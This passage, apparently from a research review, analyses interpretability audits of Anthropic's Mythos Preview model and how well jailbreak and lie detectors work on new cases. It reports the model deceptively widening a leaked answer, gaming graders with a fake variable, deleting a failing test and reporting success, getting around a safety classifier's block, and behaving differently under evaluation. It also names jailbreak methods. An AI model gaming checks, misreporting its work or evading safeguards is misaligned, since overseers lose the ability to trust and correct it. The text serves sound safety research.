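In another case, the model had instructions not to read certain database records, but it wrote a search that was too broad and saw the answer to its task. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests an accident. Features for cheating and privileged information became active once the answer appeared. The model submitted the leaked number with a wider margin of error than it needed, writing that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The model's text already revealed this deception, so the activations are more useful for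 judging the search, where the text alone couldn't show whether the model meant to cheat.

Interpretability tools can give conflicting evidence about how a model views its own behaviour. When a safety classifier stopped Mythos Preview from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script, the model agreed with the block but then left a place where the user could add the setting later. Features for evasion, secrecy and policy violations were active, but the verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate and "the right call". Anthropic concludes that the features tracked the act of circumventing a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong.

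That caution applies to every feature labelled "concealment". When such a feature is active, the model's activations resemble those on texts about concealment. The model might be hiding something, recognising that its action could look suspicious, or writing the kind of code that often appears in such texts. Anthropic sometimes goes further and describes the model as aware that its actions were deceptive. It also reports that its analyses indicate that Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, is aware that reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. "Awareness" in this sense requires only that the model represents the rule or the risk. Intent would also require that the model acted in order to deceive. The counterfactual tests that Smith and colleagues recommend would be better evidence of intent.

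### Unwritten reasoning about graders

Monitoring of training transcripts also found possible reward hacking that the chain of thought didn't explain. In one task, Mythos Preview had to work without macros, small programs that automate steps in a document. It used one anyway and set an unused variable, No_macro_used=True, at the top of the script. Nothing in its text explained the variable, but the verbalizer's descriptions mentioned signalling to "potential checkers" and possibly cheating detection.

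In a coding task, the model had to make five failing tests pass without changing any test files. Its solution broke a sixth test, so the model deleted that test's file, reasoning in writing that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The verbalizer's output referred to a grader at about 10% of the tokens and included a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests".

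The sparse-autoencoder features in the coding case included one for self-aware rule-breaking but none for graders. Anthropic suspects that the autoencoder was too small to learn one, and trusts the verbalizer because its references to grading were so persistent. This is plausible, but according to the system prompt, most of the model's reward came from passing the tests. An activation that encoded this prompt could easily cause the verbalizer to mention grading repeatedly, even if grading had nothing to do with the deletion.

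Anthropic didn't test whether the representations of a grader affected the outcome in either case. One could inhibit them just before the deletion and see whether the model kept the file, or tell the model that nobody would score its work.

Features related to wrongdoing can activate even when the model's behavior is acceptable. In one training task, a bug removed the tool for deleting files, so the model emptied them instead. This solution was valid, but a feature for guilt over wrongdoing activated as the model carried it out. Detecting this was still useful, because rewarding the model for an action that it represented as wrong could have taught it to ignore other restrictions.

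### What happened when Anthropic suppressed test awareness

Mythos Preview's awareness of being evaluated could have inflated its results on all of Anthropic's behavioural tests. To check for this awareness, Anthropic excluded transcripts that openly mentioned testing, then translated the model's activation at the colon before each reply into text. It found no sign of awareness in 83.0% of turns, ambiguous signs in 9.4%, and awareness in 7.6%, most of which was unstated.

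The card's headline figure is much higher, at about 29% of transcripts, and counts any conversation with at least one turn of unstated awareness. More than half of full investigations, which can contain several conversations, showed some unstated awareness, though Anthropic thinks that closing discussions about the test may have inflated this. A rate of evaluation awareness is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts turns, conversations or investigations. In real Claude Code sessions, unstated awareness appeared in seven of about 2,700 turns.

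Anthropic also built a probe from pairs of prompts, one describing a test and the other not. The probe was noisy and agreed only weakly with the verbalizer, so at least one of the two methods was often missing the model's awareness of being tested or often detecting it where it was absent.

To test whether awareness of being tested or observed affected behaviour, Anthropic inhibited three directions in an earlier version of the model. These directions represented being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. As controls, Anthropic also steered with unrelated directions, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. Inhibiting the awareness directions moderately increased misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. The inhibited model still misbehaved less than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10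 for deception.

This is reassuring about deception, but it doesn't directly show how the model behaves in ordinary use. The inhibition may have left some awareness in place. It may also have weakened a more general wariness of suspicious requests, which would make the model more willing to help with misuse even when nobody was testing it.

### What a clean audit is worth

Numbers show why Lindsey and colleagues would let a clean result reduce suspicion only slightly. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a probability p that a model has a dangerous flaw. If the audit catches such a flaw with probability c and raises a false alarm with probability f, the probability after a clean result is

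p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being flawed before an audit, and the audit wrongly flags 5% of models that have no flaw. A clean result then lowers the probability of a flaw to about 7.6% if the audit catches 30% of flaws, and to about 1.2% if it catches 90%. The size of the drop depends mostly on this catch rate, which auditors rarely know.

Researchers can estimate it with model organisms, at least for planted flaws. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had an automated auditor, built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, examine the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please a biased reward model. With an NLA, the auditor could find the root cause without seeing any training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary text did not reliably help. The NLA's training text contained none of the documents about reward-model biases, but the researchers built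 the NLA from a copy of the audited model, which had already learned what those documents said.

The auditor had some help that it wouldn't get in practice. The researchers chose a layer where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model biases, and NLAs from a later layer never named reward models. They also changed the grading rules to give more credit to evidence from a model's internals, after finding that the old rules undervalued it. A flaw planted through explicit documents may also be easier to put into words than one that arose in ordinary training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention that a model may be unable to describe the trigger for a hidden behaviour that other methods can detect.

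Another weakness is that Anthropic audited its own model. It trained Mythos Preview, built the tools, chose the concepts to search for and decided which transcripts to publish. Claude models also sorted the alarms and graded many of the results, so a shared blind spot could affect several steps at once. Outside groups, including Andon Labs, tested the model's behaviour, but the published analysis of its activations is Anthropic's own. Readers of the card can't rerun that analysis because they have neither the weights nor the transcripts.

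Alignment reviews can miss problems, as Anthropic found with Mythos Preview. The company held a 24-hour review, which it judged successful, before making an early version widely available to staff in February 2026. Staff later recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. Anthropic acknowledges that it didn't know how much risk these versions posed when it first deployed them, partly because its automated tests did not imitate long sessions on networked computers well. Interpretability helped to explain many of the incidents, but only after they had happened.

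In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

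## Testing whether a detector works on new cases

An audit's catch rate on familiar flaws may not hold for unfamiliar ones. Jailbreak detectors have the same problem, because attackers keep inventing new prompts after a detector is built. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases used to build a detector and the cases it is used on. The table lists seven shifts, roughly from easiest to hardest.

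| What changes | What to hold out | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts of a known kind | Individual prompts and near-copies of them | Accuracy drops on prompts that differ only in detail |
| Harmful goal | Whole topics, such as fraud | The detector catches a disguised request about weapons but misses the same disguise around fraud |
| Attack family | Every prompt made with one attack method | The detector catches role-play but misses ciphers |
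| Dataset | A whole collection, both harmful and harmless | The detector misses most attacks, or flags most harmless prompts |
| Conversation length | Long documents and long conversations | A short harmful passage goes unnoticed, or every long conversation sets off an alarm |
| The model's training | A later version of the model | Scores keep their order but move across the threshold |
| The model | All data from another model | The same recipe gives a weak or reversed signal |

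### New prompts of a known kind

The usual test is to split one dataset at random, train the detector on most of it and test on the rest. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) show in *False Sense of Security* that this test can prove little. They paired datasets of harmful and harmless prompts, held back 20% of the prompts for testing, and trained a simple classifier on the activations at the last token of the last layer. Accuracy was above 98% for every model and every pair of datasets.

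A naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short sequences of words, was 84–100% accurate, and mostly above 95%. The probes may not have used the same cues, but they could have done well on this test from the wording alone.

To test what the probes had learned, a second experiment used GPT-4o to rewrite harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes classified only 8–37% of these correctly and flagged the rest as harmful. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless versions to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to 83–100%. The probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process.

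Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns rather than harmfulness. This fairly describes the probes they tested, but the harmless training examples were ordinary instructions and questions, with none phrased like an attack. A probe also trained on the rewritten prompts might have detected harmfulness, so the experiment doesn't show that the activations lack information about it.

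### Unseen harmful goals

*Hiding in Plain Text* (Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that keep a harmful goal but change its framing, for example by presenting a guide to cheating in exams as research for a film. The paper's detector, FrameShield, is supposed to respond only to the framing, so it should work on new goals.

They first train a small network on pairs of prompts that share either a goal or a framing. It converts the model's activations into two lists of numbers, one for each. FrameShield then takes the framing lists of about 1,200 harmless prompts and finds the main directions in which they vary. For a new prompt, it measures how much of the framing list lies outside those directions:

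s = ‖z − Pz‖²

Here z is the framing list after rescaling, and Pz is the part of z along the main directions. A high s means the framing is unusual for a harmless prompt. FrameShield flags the prompt if s exceeds a threshold set at the 95th percentile.

The researchers held out whole categories to test new goals. One version of FrameShield reads the final layer, and another reads the layer that best separated harmful from harmless calibration prompts. The table gives accuracy on known goals, then on unseen ones.

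| Model | Final layer | Chosen layer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 82% / 72% | 76% / 83% |
| Llama 2 7B | 58% / 69% | 80% / 72% |
| Vicuna 7B | 67% / 72% | 81% / 73% |
| Vicuna 13B | 76% / 79% | 81% / 59% |
| Mistral 7B | 79% / 67% | 76% / 83% |
| Qwen2 0.5B | 66% / 74% | 74% / 80% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79% / 72% | 94% / 65% |
| Qwen3 4B | 76% / 73% | 89% / 75% |

Farzam and colleagues call the gap relatively small in most cases. That is reasonable for the final-layer version, which never lost more than 12 points. But the best result on known goals, 94% on Qwen2.5 7B, came from the chosen-layer version and fell by 29 points on new goals. Picking a layer by its performance on calibration prompts may have fitted the detector to the known goals.

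The framing list also contained information about the goal. In Qwen2.5 7B, differences in framing explained 27% of the list's variation and differences in goal explained 19%, so a new goal could change the score even when the framing stayed the same. The goals may not have been entirely new either, because the researchers rebuilt the harmless reference set without the held-out categories but do not describe retraining the network that separates goals from framings.

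### Unseen attack families

A new attack method is usually a harder test than a new goal. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts. The methods included leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits, and prefix injection, which makes the model start its reply with a set phrase. The paper reports 10,800 attempts, although 35 × 300 is 10,500. Another 300 prompts without any attack would account for the difference.

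They ran the prompts on five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and an automated grader marked an attempt as successful if the reply fulfilled the harmful request. Most methods rarely worked, with a median success rate between 2% and 26% depending on the model, but one method succeeded more than 90% of the time on Ministral 8B.

Kirch and colleagues trained probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They compared a linear probe with two non-linear ones, a small transformer and an MLP with eight hidden units. Non-linear probes can respond to combinations of activations that no single direction captures. When every attack method appeared in both the training and the test data, the probes that combined all layers were over 80% accurate on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

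The researchers then took the ten most successful attack methods and left out one at a time. Accuracy on the omitted method was often below that of random guessing, and the average was typically under 70%. Ministral, the only one of the five models without safety fine-tuning, was the exception, with consistently higher accuracy. The non-linear probes had no consistent advantage on unseen attacks.

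Some of this drop may come from the threshold. The researchers trained the probes on equal numbers of successes and failures, but no method worked more than about 14% of the time on Llama 3.2 3B. If the held-out attempts kept their natural success rate, always predicting failure would have been right at least 86% of the time. A probe could rank the attempts well and still have low accuracy because it predicted too many successes. An AUROC for each held-out method would show whether this happened.

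### Do different jailbreaks share a mechanism?

Kirch and colleagues also used their probes to change the models' behaviour. For a linear probe, they steered along its weights. A non-linear probe has no single direction to follow, so they repeatedly took small steps that brought the probe's output closer to a target:

h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h

Here L is the squared difference between the probe's raw output and the target, and η is the step size. They did this at every token in a middle layer and limited the strength so that scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same. The table shows how often the models complied with 100 plain harmful requests, averaged over the five models.

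| Probe used | Pushed toward compliance | Pushed toward refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0% | 21.0% |
| Linear | 27.8% | 15.2% |
| Transformer | 24.4% | 12.8% |
| MLP | 41.0% | 4.8% |

The MLP intervention reduced compliance more than brief safety fine-tuning on the same data, which reduced it to 11.8%. This is good evidence that the MLP had found something that affects compliance. However, the requests in this test contained no jailbreak, so the experiment doesn't show that the 35 attacks work by making the same changes.

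Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt, but they acknowledge that a shared mechanism could exist in a form their probes can't detect. Ball and colleagues found that a direction from one class of jailbreaks could be used to weaken others, which suggests that the classes have something in common.

Both results would fit the idea that jailbreaks differ early in the computation but affect the same later stage. The intervention on plain requests also supports this idea, since a probe that had learned only features specific to particular attacks would probably not have affected those requests. The last token of the prompt may also be too early to look, as it was in the acronym jailbreak. Repeating the held-out test at several points in the reply would show whether different attacks look more alike there.

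Even if they do share a late mechanism, a detector that reads only the prompt needs training examples from many attack families.

### Noticing that an attack is new

A service could also try to detect that its attackers have switched to an unfamiliar method. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, describe a detector for this called Persist-3. They call an attack method used on a particular model a source. For each known source, Persist-3 measures how far a new prompt's activations lie from that source's average, allowing for how much the source normally varies. It converts the distance into a p-value, which is roughly the share of the source's own calibration prompts that lie at least as far away. Over the last ten prompts, it then computes

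C(k) = average of −log p(k)

for each known source k. A large C(k) means that source k explains the recent prompts badly. Persist-3 looks at the smallest C(k) and raises an alarm if it stays at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

Suppose the threshold is 2. If C is 3.5 for role-play attacks and 1.2 for adversarial suffixes, there is no alarm, because the prompts still fit suffix attacks well enough. If the attacker changes method and the values rise to 3.8 and 2.6, the prompts no longer fit any known source, and the alarm goes off once this has lasted for three prompts.

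The researchers tested Persist-3 with 11 attack methods and four open models, leaving out one source at a time. Halfway through a stream of 1,000 prompts, the attacks switched to the unseen source. Persist-3 detected 45.8% of these switches, and a variant that accumulates evidence over the whole stream detected 64.8%. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams that came from a single known source. But an alarm at any point in the remaining 500 prompts counted as a detection, so many attacks could have succeeded before it. Sources that resembled a known one were the hardest to detect.

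These results depend on strong assumptions: the stream contains only attack prompts, the prompts come from one source at a time, and they are independent of one another. Persist-3 needs 12 prompts from a new source before the old one stops affecting its decision. On a public service, attacks arrive among ordinary conversations from many users, so the operator would need another detector to filter the stream first. An attacker who succeeds on the first try or keeps changing methods also doesn't fit the assumptions.

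Qian and colleagues estimated the practical benefit of Persist-3 by replaying recorded attacks on Llama 2 7B. Adding it to one existing guardrail raised the share of successful attacks intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1%, and adding it to another raised the share from 30.4% to 37.4%. They assumed that sending a prompt for stricter review always prevents the harmful answer.

### Other datasets

A new dataset can differ from the training data in topic, attack and writing style all at once. Wang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts, then tested them on three new collections. The probes correctly classified 79–95% of the new harmless prompts. They detected between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench, and the results were no better for larger models.

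The training data probably made this worse. The harmless set contained instructions, while one of the two harmful sets contained questions. HarmBench and AdvBench consist mostly of instructions, so a probe that had learned to treat questions as harmful would miss nearly all of them. The probes trained on that set of questions had the lowest catch rates. Llorente-Saguer computed his harm directions after dealing with punctuation that gave away which prompts were harmful, and they separated harmful from harmless prompts in other collections much better, so a collapse like this is not inevitable.

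Accuracy can also fall sharply when the scores still rank prompts perfectly. Suppose harmful prompts score about 0.9 and harmless ones about 0.1 in the original data, but 0.4 and 0.05 in a new collection. The AUROC is still 1, but a threshold of 0.5 misses all the harmful prompts. Lowering the threshold would fix this, but operators can't know how far to lower it without labelled examples of the new attacks.

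Qiu and Li (2026), in *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, show how two detectors with fixed thresholds can make quite different errors. Their detectors read text through a separate sentence encoder and not through the protected model's activations, but the same difficulty applies to probes. One is a linear classifier. The other, JDPI, groups the harmful and the harmless training examples into clusters and compares a new prompt's distances to the nearest centre of each kind:

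p = exp(−d₁/T) / (exp(−d₁/T) + exp(−d₀/T))

Here d₁ is the distance to the nearest harmful centre, d₀ is the distance to the nearest harmless one, and T controls how sharply the score p changes between them. The researchers trained each detector on one of four datasets, then tested it on the other three without changing its threshold. The table gives averages over the 12 pairs of training and test datasets.

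| | Linear classifier | JDPI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless prompts flagged | 47.31% | 32.63% |
| Harmful prompts missed | 16.74% | 26.05% |
| Accuracy | 70.33% | 71.92% |
| AUROC | 0.764 | 0.769 |

JDPI raised fewer false alarms than the linear classifier but missed more attacks. Their AUROCs are nearly equal, so JDPI is hardly better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. Making the linear classifier's threshold stricter would probably produce most of the same difference.

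The choice of detector depends on how bad each kind of error is. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, JDPI is the better choice unless a missed attack is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a false alarm. If only one prompt in 1,000 is harmful, which is more realistic for a public service, that threshold rises to nearly 1,600 times. But a detector that flags a third of harmless prompts would be unusable there anyway, except perhaps as the first of several checks.

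The averages also hide large differences between pairs of datasets. After training on TomGibbs, a dataset of attacks written in word-substitution ciphers, the linear classifier flagged 82% of the harmless prompts in WildGuardMix, while JDPI flagged 35%. Accuracy was highest, above 90%, in transfers between WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, but those two datasets share some prompts, so some of the test prompts had already appeared in the data used to build the detectors.

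Changing the dataset appears to lower accuracy more than changing only the goals. JDPI's average accuracy was about 90% on the datasets it was built on and 72% on the others. For the chosen-layer version of FrameShield, the average fell from 81% on known goals to 74% on unseen ones. The comparison is rough because the methods and data differ, but FrameShield had an easier test. GPT-4.1 generated most of FrameShield's prompts in the style of one attack collection, so the framings stayed familiar when the goals changed.

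### Longer conversations

Probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones, even when the attack is not new. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in probes built at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long prompts raised the cost of training more than tenfold, so the researchers looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones.

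One common design, the attention probe, takes a weighted average over tokens and learns how much weight to give each one. Suppose one suspicious token gets 148 times the weight of each of the others. It accounts for about 60% of the average in a prompt of 100 tokens, but only 1.5% in a prompt of 10,000. Kramár and colleagues also found that attention probes raised too many false alarms on long prompts.

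They replaced the average with a maximum:

f = Σ maxⱼ(vᵢ·yⱼ)

where yⱼ is a processed version of the activations at token j, and each vᵢ is a learned direction. For each direction, only the token with the highest score counts, so adding harmless text can't dilute it. Another of their designs takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, which, like the moving window in Anthropic's probe, reduces the effect of a single odd token.

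The researchers' test was stricter than most because they set thresholds on data that differed from the test data, and kept long prompts, existing jailbreaks and automatically generated attacks out of both training and validation. The new detector designs handled long prompts better but only partly solved the problems of jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations. The techniques also did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the detector. Google DeepMind has used the findings in probes that now protect public versions of Gemini.

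Qiu and Li found a worse failure when they replayed conversations one turn at a time. They kept the threshold they had chosen for complete prompts and counted a conversation as flagged if the detector flagged any turn. The linear classifier, which had flagged 11% of harmless complete prompts, now flagged every conversation. Its accuracy was still 63%, because 63% of the conversations were harmful. JDPI flagged 51% of harmless conversations when it read each turn separately, and 22% when it also read the user's earlier turns. An earlier training checkpoint of JDPI had also flagged every conversation, so its advantage is not very reliable.

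### Retrained models and other models

Further training changes the activations that a probe reads. Llorente-Saguer's harm direction lost most of its catch rate when he moved it from the base version of Gemma 3 to the assistant version. Training can also change how concepts relate to one another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes transferred much better between flattering lies and other falsehoods in base models than in chat models.

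One way to avoid this problem is to keep the original model and run the retrained model's text through it. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) compares this with refitting the probe on the retrained model's activations. In two Llama models, the detectors' results matched within the margin of error. However, running a second model takes more compute, and the original model's activations can't reveal anything that only the retrained model computes, such as an objective learned from a flawed reward.

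A probe usually can't be moved to an unrelated model, because the same position in the list of activations means something different there. Researchers who report success on a dozen models have normally fitted a separate probe to each, so they have shown that their method transfers. That is useful, but anyone who applies the method to a new model needs labelled examples from that model. They also have to decide how to choose the layer and the sign of the signal before they see the test results, because the sign can differ between models. The entropy signal, for example, had opposite signs in Llama and Gemma.

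### From instructed lies to other kinds

Deception detectors face a similar problem because the easiest lies to collect are those that researchers instruct a model to tell. Detectors trained on these lies find some other kinds, but often miss lies that a model tells without instructions.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research ran an early test of whether a detector works on new cases in 2025. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that they trained linear probes on models instructed to be honest or deceptive, then tested the probes in scenarios such as insider trading, where the model deceived spontaneously. This design is sensible because a probe that had only learned to recognise an instruction to lie would not detect the deception in those scenarios.

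Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues published the same year, covers more kinds of lie. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), it contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models, in seven datasets. One of its probes was trained on lies that a model was instructed to tell. For another, the model is asked whether its last response was deceptive, the answer "No" is filled in, and the probe reads the activations at that answer.

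Neither probe could detect the lies in a dataset built from questions about hazardous knowledge. A language model that judged the transcripts was the best detector overall, but it also failed on this dataset because the text doesn't show whether the tested model knew the right answer. Only a probe trained on the benchmark itself succeeded, so the activations contained some usable signal that the other probes missed. However, the successful probe may have relied partly on quirks of the benchmark.

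A combined score can hide this kind of failure. The lie detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* had an AUROC of 0.94 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 0.98 on a 70-billion-parameter one. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for instructed lies, but between 0.53 and 0.72 for spontaneous ones. At the threshold used, the detector flagged only 9% of spontaneous lies on the smaller model and 2% on the larger. The researchers don't consider this strong evidence that the detector is broken, because the lies it missed were subtle, but human readers are also most likely to miss subtle lies.

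In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth transferred well to the other four. They failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and on a type the researchers call expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the original five kinds. This is below the 0.5 expected from chance, so the probe usually ranked true and false statements in the wrong order.

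*Did you lie?* (2026) compares lies that models tell on instruction with lies they learned in training, and finds that detectors can do substantially worse on the learned ones. It also reports that detection tends to improve with model size across 31 models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, but only for instructed lies. It doesn't test models trained to evade the detectors, and such training can weaken a probe further.

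Some of these failures come from unclear labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) points out that many "deception" probes are trained to detect lies. It tests eight of them on models that play characters with false beliefs. A model that plays a flat-earther writes false sentences without trying to fool anyone, so a detector's builders have to decide in advance whether it should flag such sentences.

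More varied training data might help, but variety alone may not be enough. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trains probes on 163,016 transcripts, including deception games, pressure to lie and false reports about the use of tools. It claims that these probes detect sabotage and deception the model doesn't put into words. However, *The Geometry of Lies* cites work by Ying and colleagues in which a probe trained on several settings did about as well as the best probe trained on a single setting.

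### A checklist for claims of generalisation

Someone who has to judge a claim that a detector works on new cases can ask five questions:

- Did the builders hold out whole attack families, or whole kinds of lie, and give a result for each? An average of 75% could include a family on which the detector catches almost nothing.
- Do the harmless test cases match the harmful ones in topic, phrasing and length? For every request about making a bomb, there should be something like a request about making bread.
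- Did the builders fix the threshold before they saw the test data? They should give the catch rate and the false-alarm rate at that threshold, as well as the AUROC.
- How well does a detector that reads only the text do on the same held-out cases? A word counter is the minimum, and a language model acting as a judge is a harder baseline to beat.
- If the claim is that the detector has found the cause of the behaviour, does changing the signal also change the behaviour on held-out cases? A push of equal strength in a random direction should have much less effect.
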